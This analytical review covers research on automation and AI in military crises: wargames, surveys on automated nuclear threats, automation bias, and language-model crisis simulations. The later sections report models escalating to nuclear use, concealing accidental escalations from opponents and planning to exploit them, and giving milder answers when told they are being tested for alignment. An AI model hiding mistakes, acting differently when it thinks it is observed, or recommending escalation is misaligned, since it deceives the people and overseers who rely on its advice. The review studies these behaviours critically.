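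In War on the Rocks, Lin-Greenberg concludes that using drones in place of crewed aircraft can make crises more stable. In RAND's game, uncrewed aircraft seemed to have the opposite effect, probably because the games began at different points. Lin-Greenberg's players started after the aircraft had been shot down. RAND's players could decide whether to shoot, and China's side attacked uncrewed targets that it might have left alone if they had been crewed. Drones could therefore make attacks more common and retaliation rarer, and neither study shows which effect is larger.

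A game could measure both. Some teams would see a foreign drone approach their ships and others would see a crewed aircraft, and each would decide whether to fire. A second set of teams would then respond to the first set's decisions. If the first set shot down far more drones than crewed aircraft, but the second set rarely retaliated for the drones, the result would strongly support Lin-Greenberg's view.

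His drones also had human pilots on the ground. The result concerns whether anyone dies. It would probably be similar for an autonomous aircraft, but it is not evidence about machine speed.

Like Horowitz, CNAS (2024) proposes agreed measures to avoid dangerous incidents with uncrewed craft, in this case between the United States and China. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who ran a CNAS wargame on the subject, told Breaking Defense that some existing agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty, and that others cover only crewed craft.

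### Nuclear threats that a computer would carry out

If people take a machine's threats more seriously than a person's, automation could affect a crisis before anyone fires. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. They report the results in *Delegating Destruction*, the journal version of work they first released in 2025.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin controls the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO attack. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat under Putin's control.

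| | 800 members of the public (2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | 117 members of Parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% for both |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

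In the 2023 survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. The survey text included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence in 2024 because a real system might allow someone to override it. Without it, the effect on willingness to defy the threat was too small to distinguish from chance. People may therefore react less to automation itself than to being told outright that nobody can stop the launch.

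Oddly, the members of Parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Each politician answered both versions, which makes a small sample more informative but also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are testing. The result is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but it needs repeating because the study had 117 participants and asked several questions.

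Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find this very hard to prove to an enemy, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about the system could weaken the threat.

These results suggest that automated threats could either reduce or increase the risk of escalation. If Britain is less willing to attack Russian forces, it is less likely to set off a nuclear exchange in this crisis. But a government that expects automated threats to work has more reason to build the system, and perhaps to invade, and the system's sensors might then register something harmless as an attack. The surveys didn't limit respondents' time, so they measure the effect of handing over a decision, not the effect of speed.

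### How readily people follow a machine

The experiments above tested how people react to a rival's machines, but people can also rely too much on their own, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Their results, published in 2024, suggest that people who know the least about AI tend to distrust it, people with slightly more knowledge trust it too much, and the bias levels off among those who know the most.

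In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was right.

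After receiving advice, cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and members of the public 23%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, while testing made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Always following an adviser who is right half the time would lower the cadets' accuracy but hardly change the public's. Much of the difference between the groups could therefore come from skill at recognising aircraft rather than attitudes to AI.

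The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. The cadets all attended an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. About 45% of the cadets invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

The most surprising result of this study of automation bias is that neither group followed the AI's advice significantly more often than the human analyst's. If officers in a headquarters accept both without checking, replacing a wrong AI with a wrong colleague might not help much. The AI could still do more harm, because the same program may advise hundreds of officers at once and make the same mistake with all of them.

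People may also check software less when it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Soldiers who have seen a program work well through a year of peacetime exercises may keep trusting it on the first day of a war, when the enemy starts to jam its sensors.

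### What a shorter deadline does to people

Kahn and colleagues also gave people a deadline of either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft, close to the nine to 20 seconds that the crew of the USS Carney had for some engagements in the Red Sea. But how much of the aircraft people could see also varied, and the later tasks were harder. A difference of three seconds is also too small to show what happens when a decision that once took ten minutes must be made in one minute.

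Psychologists have known for more than a century that people make more mistakes when they have to answer faster. How far training protects against this matters more to the military. Chess offers a fairly clean comparison, since only the time limit changes. In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall found that weaker players chose much worse moves in very fast games, while masters' moves were only slightly worse. Experts can often recognise a good move without working through the alternatives. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that even grandmasters made more and larger errors in faster games.

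A trained missile crew is probably like the chess masters when an attack looks like the ones it has practised against. The comparison is much weaker for a president in a nuclear crisis, because no president has been through hundreds of them. Unlike a chess player, who sees every piece, a missile crew may also be wrong about what is in front of it.

Apart from causing mistakes, a deadline may push people towards harsher measures by ruling out slower options, such as phoning the enemy. CSIS could test this cheaply by repeating its first round and giving half the players two minutes to choose and the rest an hour. It could also remove AI from the briefing for half of each group. If hurried players chose harsher measures whether or not the rival had AI, that would suggest speed is dangerous by itself.

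### Separating speed from automation

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect AI to affect officials' perceptions and their tendency towards groupthink in a crisis, as well as the speed of their decisions. An experiment that compares a fast AI with a slow human staff therefore can't show which of these changes caused any difference in the results.

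A better experiment would have two teams of people play against each other, each in charge of a group of ships. The ships would follow the same fixed rules in every game and would occasionally receive a false warning. Researchers would tell half the pairs of teams that junior officers were applying the rules, and the other half that an AI was. Separately, half the pairs would have 10 minutes to cancel an order to fire, and half would have 15 seconds. Researchers would count how many games ended with an attack on a crewed ship.

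The ships behave identically in every game, so any difference must come from the deadline, what players believe about the decision-maker, or luck. The invented figures below show the share of games that might end in an attack under three explanations.

| If escalation comes from | Officers, 10 minutes | Officers, 15 seconds | AI, 10 minutes | AI, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
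| Belief that a machine is deciding | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the two together | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each result would suggest a different policy. If the top row were right, replacing the AI with officers who had to act just as fast would achieve nothing, and governments should try to protect decision time, for example by keeping their ships further apart. If the middle row were right, more time would not help, and governments might do better to keep people visibly in charge. The bottom row would favour slowing down automated weapons in particular.

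About 160 games would give an 80% chance of detecting either of the first two patterns. Measuring the extra effect of combining AI with a short deadline would take about 560 games. With two people on each side, that means more than 2,000 players, far more than the number of senior officers who could spare a day. Researchers could start with students or members of the public and then repeat the most important comparison with a smaller group of officers, much as Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed the public first and then members of Parliament.

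This design leaves out an important effect of automation, which is that real AI may behave differently from a junior officer. It might miss signals of restraint, or order a blockade that makes no sense to the other side, as in RAND's game. To measure that effect, researchers could add games in which real software controls the ships and games in which officers do, with the same time to cancel an order in both. If the games with software escalated more often than those with officers, even when players had ten minutes to cancel an order, the problem would be the software's orders, and a slower version would still be dangerous.

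## Simulated crises played by language models

Since 2024, several research teams have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to find out what orders the models might give in a crisis. The results are relevant to real decisions because military staffs already consult such models, as US forces reportedly did during the campaign against Iran.

### How a simulated crisis works

A researcher makes a language model a player by giving it a written prompt that describes a crisis and lists the actions it can choose from. A program works out the results of the model's choice and adds them to the next prompt, and the model chooses again. Afterwards the researcher scores the actions.

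*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these simulations. Copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a second model summarised the consequences. The players' prompt stated that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. The researchers had to choose how many points each kind of action scored. They gave an act of posturing 4, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60, so one nuclear attack counted as much as 15 acts of posturing.

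All five models escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did in about 7% of its actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with each other, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. The models were therefore a poor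 substitute for human players, whose characters vary.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

The best-known simulation is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

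Every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

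By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threats against cities. Attacks on cities happened only three times. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to its pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

The rules partly explain the models' refusal to concede. A player that conceded lost territory immediately, and the scoring gave no credit for saving lives or avoiding war. The models couldn't see the numbers behind the options, but they could see how territory had changed after earlier turns. Payne's study had no human players, and people might also have refused to concede under these rules.

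The 95% figure for nuclear use is also less clear than it looks, because it could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. It covers every action at or above a battlefield nuclear strike on Payne's scale, and two of the actions above that point are threats.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline between the 12th and 20th turns, when the side with more territory would win. The table leaves out wins in games between copies of the same model. On Payne's scale, all-out conventional war is 100, a battlefield nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

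| | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when there was a deadline, while Claude's average action hardly changed. Claude had beaten GPT-5.2 in every open-ended game, but three of its four defeats in games with a deadline were against GPT-5.2. Claude's win rate therefore fell from 100% to 33% mostly because GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour.

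A model could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first, so these deadlines did not force faster decisions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes their effect as a "now-or-never" dynamic. A player that is behind on the last turn gains nothing from restraint, and the game ends before the opponent can retaliate, whereas a real government would still have to face the enemy the next day. In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was losing on the 15th and final turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a battlefield nuclear weapon and won.

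The deadline games also had different stories. The open-ended games were about an alliance in doubt or a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games were about scarce minerals, a disputed territory, a plot to overthrow the government or an expected nuclear attack. The prompt for the last of these included the claim that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. That claim could increase nuclear use even without a deadline.

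Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He says GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike story that had no enforced deadline. This supports the deadline explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Luck is a less likely explanation, because if GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3% of the time.

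A cleaner test would run each story with and without a final turn. Researchers could also limit how much a model may write before it chooses, which is the nearest equivalent to hurrying it. If the final turn increased nuclear use but the limit on reasoning did not, the danger would come from how people describe a crisis to the model, and giving it more time wouldn't help.

Officers often describe a situation as now or never. A staff officer at a headquarters might tell a model that the port will fall tonight unless the army acts. Some models might respond by recommending much more force, even if the officer has hours to consider the answer.

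### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the player that had the accident knew about it. The lowest nuclear-level action was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Accidents happened on 46 turns, or about one in seven, and in 18 of the 21 games.

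Two of the three attacks on cities were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in the other, and the program turned both into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne counts the accidents in his totals for the models' behaviour. Payne explains in his text that they were accidents, but the objection to the totals is fair. Still, the final warning is one step below all-out war, so a player that chose it ran at least a 5% risk of destroying the other side's cities, whether or not it knew the odds.

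No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so. Some models planned to exploit the confusion instead. Their opponents generally treated the accidents as deliberate, which is how accidental escalation could lead to a larger war.

Human leaders might also keep quiet after a mistaken launch, and an opponent might not believe them if they spoke up. But India and Pakistan had a hotline in May 2025, and officers on both sides knew they could use it. An officer who consults a language model after such a launch should ask directly whether to call the other side, because the model's answer may otherwise omit that option.

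### The same model in three studies

GPT-5.2 behaved so differently across three 2026 studies that it could seem either cautious or reckless. In Payne's games, it escalated to the level of a battlefield nuclear strike in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one.

GPT-5.2 looks much more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models many versions of 151 nuclear policy scenarios and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

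Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's rules and stories, and from opponents that kept escalating.

GPT-5.2 looks most reckless in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent asked nine models to make one decision in what the prompt presented as an academic game. Only the model's own side had nuclear weapons, the enemy couldn't retaliate, and the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was already winning comfortably.

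Touchent mainly wanted to know whether language matters, and for some models it does. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. The facts of the crisis were the same each time. Each version had only 30 runs, so these percentages are rough, but the large differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

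Models also give different answers when only the order of the options changes. In the escalation scenarios used by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same question were the same only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others.

An officer in a hurry may ask a model for advice only once. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, the officer has a 20% chance of seeing only that recommendation and an 80% chance of never learning that the model sometimes makes it. A headquarters could have software repeat the question and show officers all five answers within seconds. But even if the answers agreed, the advice could still be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

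### Telling a model that it is being tested

Adding one sentence to a prompt can also make a model's stated willingness to start a war much lower. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He set each of five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to high or low, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

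Average willingness fell by 13.4 points, from about 21 to seven, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success. On average, they gave civilian deaths about the same relative weight as before.

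Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceptive. The sentence mentions human values, so it may have acted as an instruction to prioritize them. Researchers could check this by telling some models that they are being tested for strategic skill instead. If willingness fell again, the mention of a test would probably be the cause, but if it rose, the models would be responding to whatever quality the sentence named.

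Either way, the result weakens every study of this kind, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. A model that looks restrained in a simulation could be more aggressive when an officer asks for real advice. A model could also be more aggressive in a simulation than in real use, because it may treat nuclear war in a game as harmless. Touchent presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

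A figure such as 95% therefore describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt and set of rules. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the prompts differ only in the factor being tested, but even these may not carry over to real use. In Chupilkin's experiment, going from a low to a high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations without the added sentence and by only 0.79 with it. The effect of a deadline might also shrink or grow with the wording of the prompt.

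### Models and students with the same briefings

Comparing models with human players under the same rules can show whether the models escalate more. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and action menus that American university students had used in four crisis simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Each student team represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

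The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, most of the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. There also seems to have been only one student team for each role, so nobody knows how often two student teams would have agreed.

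Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Mistral, Claude and Gemini, and the students' increase was in the middle. Yet all the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. An officer who reads only the explanation could therefore think a recommendation is milder than it is.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found a similar drift in 90 simulations with three older models. On Drinkall's scale of expected civilian harm, the average strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models also differed, with Llama 3.1 choosing about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 choosing 0.9. The simulations had no human players, so the results don't show whether officers would have drifted as far.

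### Do these games say anything about war?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article for War on the Rocks, call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames. They see wargames as a way to study how people think and decide, and contests between programs as a search for the best move. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* makes a milder criticism, that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author is building more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and drawing on exercises with human players.

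Payne agrees that nobody is about to let a chatbot launch missiles. He defends the simulations in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* by saying that language models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project begun in 2025 that is meant to use such models to draft operations plans and test courses of action in automated wargames.

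Panda and Reddie's criticism is strongest when these games are used to predict what governments will do. A president has advisers, allies and voters, and may be afraid of dying. The models in Payne's tournament had none of these, and the game usually ended when one side won, so it didn't cover the aftermath. The turns also had no fixed length, so the games can't show whether a ten-minute crisis is more dangerous than a ten-day one.

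The criticism is weaker when the question is what advice a model will give, because then the model itself needs testing. The evidence already shows that recommendations can change with a final deadline, the language the model reasons in or a sentence about testing, and sometimes when nothing of substance has changed. A staff with hours to decide can notice this and ask again, but one that adopted the model to save time may act on the first answer.

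Both criticisms apply to Thunderforge's automated wargames. If language models play the enemy, a plan may look good because it beats opponents that never concede and seldom treat an accident as an accident. Chinese commanders might behave very differently, and a planner who relied on the simulation would not discover this until a war.

None of these studies measured how a model's advice affects a person's decisions. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same crisis and randomly divide them into four groups, with or without advice from a model and with either five minutes or two hours to decide. If the advice made officers choose harsher measures only when they had five minutes, a headquarters would have good reason to keep language models out of its most urgent decisions. If it did so under both time limits, giving officers more time would not be enough to prevent the effect.
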